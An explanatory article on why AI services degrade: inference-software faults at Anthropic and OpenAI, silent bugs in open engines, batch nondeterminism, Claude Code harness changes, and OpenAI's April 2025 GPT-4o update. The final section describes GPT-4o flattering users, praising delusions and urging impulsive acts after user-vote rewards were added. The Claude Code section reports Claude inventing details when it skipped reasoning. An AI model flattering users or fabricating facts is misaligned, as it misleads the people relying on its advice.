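According to Anthropic's postmortem, the fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. A notice that Anthropic posted on 29 August almost certainly concerns the same fault, since the models and dates match. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a copy of the notice on an outage-tracking site, gives the period for Opus 4.1 as 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August. In the notice, Anthropic warned of "lower intelligence, malformed responses" and trouble with tool calls in Claude Code, and blamed a new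 version of its inference software.

The notice conflicts with the postmortem on how long the problem affected Opus 4. At 17:02 UTC on 29 August, Anthropic was still restoring the model's old software, and it did not close the incident until the early hours of 30 August. Opus 4 users were therefore probably exposed for at least a day longer than the postmortem indicates.

Anthropic had reversed the change for Opus 4.1 by 28 August, but the fault continued on Sonnet 4 for five more days, which is harder to explain. The notice of 29 August did not mention Sonnet 4, so the engineers may not have realised that it was affected too. Reports about Sonnet 4 would have been hard to interpret in those days because the routing error on the same model was at its worst.

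### ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024

An earlier incident at OpenAI had a similar cause but far more obvious effects. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began producing strings of words that made no sense. Gizmodo quoted a user who said that replies would begin normally and then "devolve into nonsense".

OpenAI traced the problem to "an optimization to the user experience" in *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an incident report on its status page. OpenAI's inference kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip, gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations. The company explained that a language model represents tokens as numbers and that ChatGPT had chosen slightly wrong numbers. These numbers are only labels, so neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words.

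Models generate each token based on the ones before it, which fits the way replies became incoherent. One stray word may do little harm, and an English answer from Claude could continue normally after a Thai greeting. If wrong tokens keep appearing, the model soon has mostly nonsense to continue from. ChatGPT's errors were probably much more frequent than Claude's, though OpenAI's report gave neither an error rate nor the number of users affected.

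OpenAI posted its first notice at 23:40 UTC and announced seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. ChatGPT was operating normally by 07:14 the next morning. Like Anthropic's corrupted output, the fault came from a change meant as an improvement. It occurred on GPUs, so token-selection faults are not limited to TPUs.

### Visible and plausible errors

Companies generally found the visible faults sooner. The table gives the time each one lasted before the company reversed or repaired it.

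| Fault | Model | Evidence that the model was affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | ChatGPT (model not named) | Confirmed | About 7.5 hours from the first notice |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 | Confirmed | 2.4 days |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 | Confirmed | 3 to 5 days, depending on the source |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | Confirmed | 8 days |
| Lost top token | Haiku 3.5 | Confirmed | 9 or 10 days |
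| Lost top token | Opus 3 | Suspected, from user reports | 17 or 18 days |
| Lost top token | Sonnet 4 | Suspected, not reproduced | 10 days, according to the incident log |

The comparison is rough because faults that affect more people also tend to be found sooner, and neither company has published how many users any of these faults affected. Sonnet 4 produced corrupted output for almost as long as Haiku 3.5 lost tokens, so visible errors are not always fixed quickly.

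Still, there are good reasons to expect the pattern. A single screenshot of Thai text in an English answer is convincing evidence of a fault. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, users posted stray Chinese text from the company's models, and someone from OpenAI support replied that they could "definitely see" it. The thread does not establish the cause, which may have had nothing to do with token selection, but nobody had to argue about whether something was wrong. A user who receives the model's second-choice word has no such evidence, because a healthy model also produces second-choice words whenever the temperature is above zero.

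A program can also check for visible corruption. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test would catch a Thai greeting in an English answer but not a poorly chosen English word or a wrong digit in a sum. To detect a lost top token directly, engineers need to know which token the software should have chosen. They can set the temperature to zero, as in the case Anthropic found in December 2024, or run the same calculation on different hardware. Anthropic's short test program for the top-k bug gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs) and wrong ones on TPUs.

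## How common silent errors are in inference software

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can count the faults in the software that runs their models, because the code and the bug records are private. The closest public evidence comes from open-source inference engines, programs that anyone can download to run a language model. Their developers track bugs in public on GitHub, so researchers can read what users reported and how it was fixed.

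*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs from a sample of reports on five popular engines. About 65 per cent crashed the program. Many of the rest were still obvious because the program froze, ran slowly or had a broken feature. Only 13 per cent gave unexpected output, and another 1 per cent were internal faults that the program failed to detect.

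Of the 664 bugs that appeared while an engine was loading a model or answering requests, 102 (15 per cent) produced unexpected text. More than half of these gave garbled characters or meaningless sentences, which a user would notice immediately. The others gave repeated strings, answers of the wrong length, or answers that varied even with randomness switched off. None of these categories quite describes a fluent but wrong answer. Such faults may be rarer, or users may not have recognised them as bugs.

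Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, looked specifically for the bugs behind silent degradations, which they call silent errors. They searched the bug reports of two engines, vLLM and SGLang, for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage". They found 90 silent errors and analysed the 70 whose reports the developers had closed. The most common symptom, at 43.8 per cent, was text that looked valid but scored lower on standard benchmarks. The causes came from every level of the software:

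| Cause | Share | Example of this kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Serving framework, which manages requests and execution | 30.6% | An error in recording a sequence of GPU operations for reuse |
| The engine's version of the model | 25.5% | Attention limited to recent text in every layer |
| Low-level kernels | 24.5% | Numbers too large for a compressed format |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% | Rounding errors that build up in a 16-bit running total |

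The percentages don't match whole numbers of bugs out of 70, so the researchers probably counted some bugs under more than one cause. Because they searched for complaints about quality, their figures describe the silent errors users reported and can't be used to calculate a rate for the software as a whole.

### How far this applies to closed services

Open engines have to run many models on very different machines. Liu and colleagues attributed 29 per cent of causes to incompatible hardware, software versions and missing components. A company that runs a few of its own models on machines it controls should have fewer such problems. But users of an open engine can read its code and compare its output with another program's, so they can report faults that a chatbot's users could not identify. Neither study measures how many requests each bug affected.

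*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from inside a closed service. It uses incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's GPT models for other businesses. In 14.5 per cent of the high-severity incidents studied, the service returned an invalid result without reporting an error. Most of these, 10.7 per cent of the total, involved poor-quality answers, and the rest involved faulty content filters.

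It is probably a coincidence that Microsoft's 14.5 per cent is close to the 15 per cent from the open engines, since one study counted incidents and the other counted bugs. Microsoft's figure also covers only incidents that someone noticed, judged severe and investigated in detail, so it is a poor guide to mild degradations. Humans reported 38.3 per cent of all the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent for Microsoft's other cloud services. The gap is partly due to the newness of the generative AI services, almost half of which were still in development or preview.

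A study of engine code leaves out many causes of serious incidents. In the Microsoft records, infrastructure and configuration problems caused 51.7 per cent of the high-severity incidents, and code bugs caused only 21.5 per cent. An engine without bugs can still give bad answers if it runs on a faulty GPU or with the wrong settings.

### The Gemma 3 fault

When Google's open model Gemma 3 ran on the inference engine vLLM, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, fell by nearly 30 per cent. The engine gave no error or warning. According to Gu and colleagues, developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the cause.

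The fault was in attention, the part of a model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. NVIDIA's *Gemma 3 with Variable Sliding Window Attention* explains that Gemma 3 combines two kinds of layer. Global layers can use the whole text, while sliding-window layers use only the most recent part. vLLM mistakenly applied the window to every layer, so no layer could use text outside it.

One of the test prompts asked for the total cost of a sandwich order. Gemma 3 correctly answered $29 when run on Hugging Face's Transformers, a slower program that many developers trust as a reference. On vLLM, the same model correctly calculated the cost of the sandwiches, crisps and biscuits as $15, $3 and $2, but then added them up as 15 + 15 + 15 and gave a total of $100. Anyone reading that answer would probably conclude that Gemma 3 was bad at arithmetic.

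A similar mistake in SGLang, which set the window to the wrong size, made Gemma 3 produce garbage.

### Comparing a fast engine with a trusted one

In about half of the closed reports in the *EKKA* study, developers compared the faulty engine with another program, a method called differential debugging. The developer runs the same model and prompt in both programs, records the intermediate values, and looks for the first place where they differ. The final text is of little help in locating the fault, because a fault anywhere in the model can produce the same wrong answer.

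The comparison is laborious because a fast engine such as vLLM organises its work differently from Transformers. Attention, for example, needs three sets of numbers called queries, keys and values. Transformers calculates them in three separate components, while vLLM uses one. A developer has to match the components and rearrange the numbers before comparing them. Gu and colleagues built a tool, also called EKKA, in which a language model matches the components and writes the code that lines up the numbers.

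Even then, the values never match exactly. Both programs usually calculate in 16-bit or even shorter formats, and each rounds slightly differently. The normal size of the difference varies from component to component, so no fixed limit would suit them all. EKKA therefore calculates an error ratio:

R = ‖Xₜ − Yᵣ‖ / (‖Xᵣ − Yᵣ‖ + ε)

Xₜ stands for the values from the fast engine under test and Xᵣ for those from the trusted program, both in low precision. Yᵣ stands for the trusted program's values in full precision, usually 32-bit. The double bars denote the distance between two sets of values, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

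The ratio is the fast engine's error divided by the error that rounding alone causes in the trusted program. If the trusted program's error is 0.020 and the fast engine's is 0.021, the ratio is 1.05 and nothing is wrong. In the Gemma 3 case, the ratio at the attention step was 17, which in this example would mean a fast-engine error of 0.34.

In the researchers' tests, 99 per cent of correct components had ratios below 1.41, while the faulty components in nine reproduced bugs had ratios from 3.13 to 1,093.75. EKKA uses a threshold of 1.5 and looks for the first component after which the ratio stays high, because a real fault passes bad values on to later components, whereas a mistake in lining up the numbers usually causes a single spike.

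On a benchmark of 17 real faults, EKKA identified the faulty component 80 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 88 per cent within five attempts. Each attempt could name three suspects. A diagnosis cost about $30. In a test with a weaker language model, EKKA found the Gemma 3 fault in all five attempts, while one general-purpose coding agent found it once and another never found it.

The researchers also ran EKKA on bug reports that were still open. It diagnosed four faults, which the engines' developers confirmed. One was another Gemma 3 fault in vLLM. The engine had left out the token that marks the start of a text, which lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems. Another of the four, a kernel fault affecting the Qwen 2 model in SGLang, is also among the 17 benchmark cases, so the two sets of evidence partly overlap.

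The 80 per cent figure applies to faults that suit the method. Of the 70 closed bugs, 36 were in the model or its kernels, the parts EKKA covers, and the benchmark includes only 12 of those. The researchers left out the other 24 because those bugs required unavailable hardware, very large models, unsupported features, old software or unusual conditions. The benchmark's other five cases came from later reports.

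EKKA also needs a trusted program that runs the same model, which may not exist for a new design. It works poorly for failing hardware and for faults in how an engine schedules requests or handles several at once. Liu and colleagues describe one such fault in the engine llama.cpp, where simultaneous requests shared a variable used in choosing tokens, so each could interfere with the others. The method also could not have found Anthropic's routing error, which was outside the model's computation.

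### The same prompt in a different batch

An inference engine can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero and without a bug. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traced most of this variation to batch size, which changes with server load.

Batch size matters because computers round as they add. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 again gives 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

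A model computes an enormous number of such sums. With a large batch, a GPU can keep all its cores (parallel processing units) busy by giving each sum to one core. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The number of requests in the batch can therefore change a user's answer, although the other users' text does not leak into it.

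Thinking Machines argued that a server given exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same output. The answer to a user's prompt can still vary because the user can't control which other requests the server receives. Many engineers had blamed this variation on the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish their work, but Thinking Machines argued that this order plays no part in normal inference.

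Thinking Machines asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". All 1,000 answers were identical when the model ran with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

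In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a smaller model. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged quickly after the first difference. Most such differences are harmless, like the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences can change a reasoning model's chain of thought and affect its accuracy.

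This variation makes real bugs harder to find. An engineer who reruns a failed prompt on a quiet test server gets a different batch, so a fault that depends on batch size, like Anthropic's compiler fault, may not reappear. Because answers can also change without a fault, tests have to tolerate small numerical differences, and some real faults are small enough to pass. Thinking Machines warns against raising the tolerance when a test fails. People testing a service from outside have the same problem, so they need to compare many answers statistically.

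*Bug Report*, one user's unconfirmed post on Hugging Face's site, describes a fault in Transformers, the program that EKKA uses as its trusted reference. Engines often add filler tokens, called padding, to make the prompts in a batch equally long. When the user's prompt included an image and had exactly seven padding tokens, the model stopped following instructions and wrote something like a caption. The user wrote that this "looks like sampling variance", although it happened every time on two versions of the software.

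Batch-invariant kernels make such faults easier to reproduce but don't prevent them. The Gemma 3 fault, for example, would give the same wrong answer every time. vLLM and SGLang have both added modes that use these kernels. The main drawback is that they are slower. In Thinking Machines' own test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the improved version of its method. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown in SGLang, where a single request for repeatable output slowed a batch of 11 from 931 tokens per second to about 415. They suggest that this slowdown may explain why engineers mostly use such modes for debugging and verification.

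Researchers have since looked for methods that need less compute. Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens at full speed, then checks them in fixed-size groups and redoes any that differ. More than half of requests needed no tokens redone. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding and scheduling to keep the batch's shape the same, because most existing kernels then give a token the same result anywhere in the batch.

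Engineers now also use AI agents to write faster kernels, and these kernels can reintroduce batch dependence. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found that 19 of 83 published AI-generated kernels that process batches gave results that depended on the batch. The usual tests check only whether a kernel is fast and close enough to the right answer, so they can miss this fault. When the researchers added a check for batch dependence to three kernel-writing agents, the share of kernels that passed it rose from 67.6 to 91.9 per cent, and the kernels kept 91.8 per cent of their average speedup.

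## Changes to the product around an unchanged model

In March and April 2026 Claude Code got worse for many users. Anthropic says the model behind it stayed the same, and Mint quotes a post from a company account that "the models themselves didn't regress". On 23 April Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness, the software around the model. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and Cowork, an Anthropic product that runs on it. According to Anthropic, they did not affect developers whose own programs called the models through its API.

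| Change | Dates in 2026 | Purpose | Effect | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Shorter waits | Less reasoning before answers | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour | 26 March – 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to an old session | Reasoning lost on every later turn | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 – 20 April | Shorter output | Worse code | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

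The problems users saw depended on the date and on how they worked. Between 26 March and 7 April, the default effort setting gave users less reasoning, and leaving a session idle for an hour damaged its history, so some users had both problems and others had neither. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes was active, at least for people running the latest version.

If they had worked as designed, all three changes would have reduced the number of tokens Anthropic's servers had to process. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links such changes to an industry-wide shortage of computing power, and notes that Anthropic's API had recently been available only 98.95 per cent of the time. This does not establish that Anthropic's main aim was to save money, because processing fewer tokens also benefits users, who wait less and use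 up less of their allowances.

### Less reasoning by default

Claude can write out its reasoning before it answers. With more tokens for this reasoning, it can consider several causes of a bug, check which other files use a function, and catch a mistake before acting on it.

Anthropic treats the trade-off between quality and speed as a curve, picks several points on it as effort levels, and makes one the default. Users can choose another level with the /effort command.

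When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set Claude Code's default reasoning effort to high. At that setting, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort avoided these long waits and completed most tasks much faster, with only a slight loss of intelligence. It also made users' allowances last longer.

Anthropic and its critics disagree about how openly the company made the change. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote in the Hacker News thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* (2026) that a dialog had told users about the new default and let them opt out, and that Claude Code had displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. Zhang, in *Claude Code's Feb–Mar 2026 Updates Quietly Broke Complex Engineering*, counters that the default dropped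 "without fanfare for many users". One programmer who replied to Cherny had not known about the change until output quality "nosedived", and estimated that he had lost a day's work because of it.

Both accounts can be true, since people often close a dialog without reading it. Anthropic later made the setting more prominent, with notices at startup and an on-screen selector. It also brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that requests high effort for a single turn. Most users still stayed on medium. Some may have preferred the speed, but others probably didn't realise the setting explained their worse results.

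On 6 April, Cherny was still defending medium effort as the default. He called it a "sweet spot" for most users and offered only to test high effort for business customers. The next day, Anthropic restored high effort for everyone. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, added an "xhigh" level between high and max, which is now that model's default.

### Reasoning deleted after a pause

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so Claude Code resends the whole conversation each time, including the results of tool calls and Claude's earlier reasoning. In a long session, this can be hundreds of thousands of tokens.

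Prompt caching avoids most of the repeated work. The server stores the results of processing a conversation, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, it reuses them and processes only the new text. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (Ben Vanik, 2026) estimates the price of Opus at $1.50 per million tokens read from the cache, compared with $18.75 per million written to it.

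Claude Code's cache normally lasts an hour for subscribers. When someone returns after a longer break, the server must reprocess the entire conversation, which engineers call a full cache miss. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports Cherny's extreme example of a 900,000-token conversation. At Vanik's prices, reading that conversation from the cache would cost $1.35, and writing it to the cache again $16.88. Subscribers pay a flat fee, but a miss of this size uses up a significant part of their allowance.

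Anthropic's engineers wanted to make that first request smaller. Since the cache was gone anyway, Claude Code could drop all but the most recent block of Claude's reasoning for that request, then go back to normal. But because of a bug, once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request also made the server discard all reasoning except the latest block.

Suppose a programmer completes three turns, takes a 90-minute break and then continues. Each turn consists of one message from the programmer and Claude's work in response, including one block of reasoning. The table shows which earlier turns' reasoning was still available to Claude. It assumes that reasoning cleared at the break would have stayed cleared, though Anthropic's description is ambiguous on this point.

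| Turn | Reasoning visible as designed | Reasoning visible with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | From turn 1 | From turn 1 |
| 3 | From turns 1 and 2 | From turns 1 and 2 |
| 4 (after lunch) | From turn 3 | From turn 3 |
| 5 | From turns 3 and 4 | From turn 4 |
| 6 | From turns 3 to 5 | From turn 5 |
| 7 | From turns 3 to 6 | From turn 6 |

In turn 4, the programmer asks Claude to fix a rounding error at an online shop's checkout. Claude reasons that the tax reports also use the shared rounding function, so it leaves that function alone and edits the checkout code. In turn 5 it writes a test. In turn 6 the programmer asks it to remove duplicated code. Claude can still see its edit, the test and the whole written conversation, but not its reason for leaving the shared function alone, so it might move the fix into that function and break the tax reports.

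If the programmer sent another message while Claude was running the test, Claude Code counted it as a new turn and dropped even the reasoning behind the work in progress. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it was doing what it did. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

The deletions also caused cache misses. The request in turn 5 lacked a block of reasoning that the request in turn 4 had contained, so the two stopped matching at that point and the server could not reuse its stored results for anything after it. The next turn removed another block and caused another miss. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected, but it has not published how much extra usage the bug caused.

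The bug was probably not the only reason. On 12 April, two days after Anthropic fixed it, Cherny commented in *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage*, a discussion started by cmaster11 (2026). He blamed expensive cache misses when users with million-token context windows returned to old sessions. Such a session has one full miss after every long break, even if Claude Code works correctly.

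Claude Code had other faults of this kind. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that the version of 10 April fixed two faults in resuming sessions. One lost part of the conversation when the session was large, and the other could connect the session to an unrelated conversation from a subagent, a helper that Claude starts for part of a task. On 14 April Anthropic fixed a fault that cut the cache lifetime from an hour to five minutes for subscribers who had switched off telemetry, the automatic reporting of usage data. The postmortem mentions none of these faults, and the changelog does not give the number of users affected.

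Anthropic calls an idle session a "corner case", meaning an unusual situation that tests easily miss, but some users routinely returned to such sessions. Willison had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, had recently closed dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

A commenter quoted in InfoQ's article suspected that Anthropic had wanted to cut its own costs and used waiting time as "a convenient excuse". Anthropic gives waiting time as the reason in its summary, but further down it writes that the change would reduce the user's cost of resuming a session. The suspicion is plausible because processing fewer tokens also saves Anthropic computing power, but the company was open about wanting to process fewer.

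Even a correct version would have removed some useful reasoning. In the example, Claude would have permanently lost its reasoning from turns 1 and 2. Anthropic has not published a measurement of how much the intended deletion would have affected quality.

### A limit on words

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. Anthropic says this makes the model smarter on hard problems but also uses more output tokens. To shorten the model's answers, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that capped final answers at 100 words "unless the task requires more detail" and text between tool calls at 25 words.

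A tool call is the model's request to do something, such as read a file or run a command. A coding task can involve dozens of tool calls, and Claude often writes a short comment between them. Anthropic doesn't explain why shorter comments led to worse code. One possible reason is that the comments stay in the conversation, where Claude can use them as notes. In twenty-five words, Claude can state that a test failed in the date parser, but it can't list the causes it has already ruled out.

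Anthropic released the system prompt line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, after several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Engineers then removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

Mint describes the result as a 3 per cent drop in performance, which is too general, because the figure comes from a single evaluation that Anthropic does not name. The company gives no figure for Sonnet 4.6. It also does not specify whether the drop was in percentage points, so a model that had solved 80 per cent of the tasks before could now score 77 or 77.6 per cent. Anthropic blames the line only "in combination with other prompt changes", which it does not list.

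A drop of three percentage points would be almost impossible for one person to notice. A programmer who gives Claude ten tasks a day would see about one extra failure every three days, and the line was in place for only four days.

InfoQ cites a Reddit user who said the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user may be mistaken, because the phrase they quote, "short and concise", is not in the line Anthropic withdrew and could come from another instruction. The user also wrote a script to counteract five bad habits and reported better output. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is weak evidence because it is one person's impression of a script that changes five things at once.

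Other Reddit users found that Claude Code handed parts of a task to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in the detailed logs. The postmortem does not cover this, so it is unclear whether anything had changed.

### Stella Laurenzo's analysis

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. She filed it on Claude Code's GitHub page on 2 April, three weeks before the postmortem, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that she posted under a username that her LinkedIn page connects to her. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

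The data, however, came from one person, Ben Vanik, who worked with Laurenzo. He had Claude analyse his logs from 30 January to 1 April and published the same report under his own name. The report covers 6,852 session files, 17,871 reasoning blocks and 234,760 tool calls from four software projects.

The main finding is that Claude began changing files with less preparation. In the early period, it first read related files and checked where else the project used a function. Later, it often edited straight away.

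| Measure | 30 January – 12 February | 13 February – 7 March | 8 – 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Interruptions rose further, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, in the last days of the data. Claude also rewrote whole files more often instead of making small edits.

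Vanik also estimated how much Claude was reasoning. This became harder in March, when Claude Code gradually stopped recording the text of the reasoning. Each block of reasoning still carried a signature, which McCanna describes in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* as the reasoning in encrypted form. In the 7,146 blocks that contained both text and a signature, their lengths were closely related, with a correlation of 0.971. Vanik used the signatures to estimate that the typical length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

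McCanna adds that users receive only a summary of Claude's reasoning. The character counts therefore probably measure the summaries, so the size of the drop is more informative than the absolute lengths.

Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. His requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. Judging by the percentages, the early period contained only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. Differences in the work could account for part of the change. A Hacker News commenter also noted that Vanik's agents had produced 191,000 lines of code in one weekend, and suggested that the code had become too messy to maintain.

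Vanik wrote a script that stopped Claude from ending its work early with phrases such as "good stopping point". The report counts 173 such interventions after 8 March and none before. This is the most widely repeated figure and one of the least reliable. Vanik wrote the script in response to the problem, so it probably was not running in the early period. The report's counts also add up to different totals, 149 by type of phrase and 176 by day.

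### Anthropic's answer

Laurenzo's complaint linked the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's reasoning. Cherny replied on 6 April that this changed only what users could see, and that Claude reasoned as much as before. He suggested that when Claude analysed logs without the reasoning text, it may have wrongly concluded that the reasoning had not happened. His reply answers the claim that hiding the reasoning caused the decline, but it does not explain the drop in late February, when the logs still contained the text.

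Cherny offered another explanation for that drop. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on 9 February, it replaced the fixed reasoning budget with adaptive thinking, in which the model sets the length of its own reasoning. He accepted that reasoning might have become shorter, but maintained that the new method generally worked better.

The postmortem supports only part of Laurenzo's case. It confirms that Claude Code got worse in March and that less reasoning was one cause. But the number of reads per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 between the weeks of 9 and 16 February, before any of the three changes. The deletion bug overlapped with only the last week of the data, and Anthropic introduced the word limits two weeks after the data ended. InfoQ therefore overstates the match when it says the symptoms "align closely" with all three causes.

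Even the lower effort setting may not apply to these logs. In the same Hacker News thread, the report's author wrote that he had used max effort and switched adaptive thinking off. Laurenzo also commented that no combination of effort settings had helped. If both are right, neither the postmortem nor Cherny's reply explains most of what they saw.

The author's own explanation was that Anthropic was secretly reducing reasoning when its servers were busy. His evidence is poor. After 8 March, the estimated length of the reasoning was about 18 per cent lower outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what many users suspected. The report instead cites low values at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time, when home internet use is high. But the differences between hours are irregular, and the highest value is based on only 13 blocks.

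The evidence of a problem with adaptive thinking is stronger. Cherny read five transcripts from another user and found that Claude had sometimes not reasoned at all, even though every request asked for high effort. In those turns it invented details, including the version number of a payment service's interface and a list of software packages, but it answered correctly in the turns with long reasoning. He wrote that his team was investigating and recommended switching adaptive thinking off in the meantime. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but another soon got similarly poor results.

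Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to the complaints. Cherny described the missing reasoning on Hacker News after Laurenzo's GitHub issue had been closed, so anyone following only GitHub could have missed it. In its postmortem, Anthropic did not list the problem among the three causes or say whether it had fixed it.

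## A training update that users liked at first

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with a new round of training that made it "noticeably more sycophantic", as the company later put it. OpenAI has reported no fault in the servers or software that delivered the answers.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of its effect on beginners, gives the example of a model that accepts "18 - 12 = 5" because the user's prompt states it. OpenAI found that the April version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

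VentureBeat (2025) collected examples users had posted online. In one, ChatGPT praised a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In another, a user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity and self-trust. These screenshots can't establish how common the behaviour was, especially as some users were trying to provoke it. OpenAI confirmed the general pattern but published no figure for how often it occurred.

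### How votes entered the reward

OpenAI starts each update from a pre-trained base model. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers from people or other models. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and the training software scores them using several reward signals. The software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

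The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior), and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, recent data and memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations). One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers.

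In its simplest form, the total reward for an answer is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the answer's scores on the separate signals, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights that determine how much each score counts. If the weights have to add up to 1, a new signal takes its weight from the others. Giving votes a weight of v changes the total to:

R′ = (1 − v)R + v × (vote score)

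OpenAI has not published its weights or exact formula, so the numbers in this example are invented. A user asks ChatGPT about a plan to leave a job and put all their savings into a gift shop. A candid answer points out that the plan does not account for rent, while a flattering one calls the plan brave and original. The existing signals score the candid answer higher, but users who vote on answers prefer the flattering one.

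| Answer | Existing signals | Vote score | Total, votes at 25% | Total, votes at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.690 |

Without votes, the candid answer scores 0.80 and the flattering answer 0.60. The flattering answer scores higher once votes carry more than about 28.6 per cent of the weight. Training then makes that answer more likely, although nobody has told the model to flatter and the old signals still count for most of the total.

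Two changes can also cause a reversal that neither would cause alone. Suppose votes have a weight of 25 per cent, and a memory feature lets the flattering answer mention the user's old dream of owning a shop, which raises its score on the existing signals from 0.60 to 0.64. The candid answer would win by 0.80 to 0.64 with the memory feature alone, and by 0.700 to 0.675 with votes alone. With both, the flattering answer would win by 0.705 to 0.700. Engineers who tested each change separately would have approved both.

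In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Votes had probably added to the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A direct test would be to repeat the training without the vote reward and compare the two models, but OpenAI did not report doing this.

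It is also unclear whether OpenAI had used votes in training before this update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement the company published on 29 April, described them as a regular part of how it teaches its models. Three days later, OpenAI called them an additional reward signal in this update. Willison was surprised that the company had apparently not used them this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

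### The decision to launch

Before the launch, OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, including those for behaviour. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

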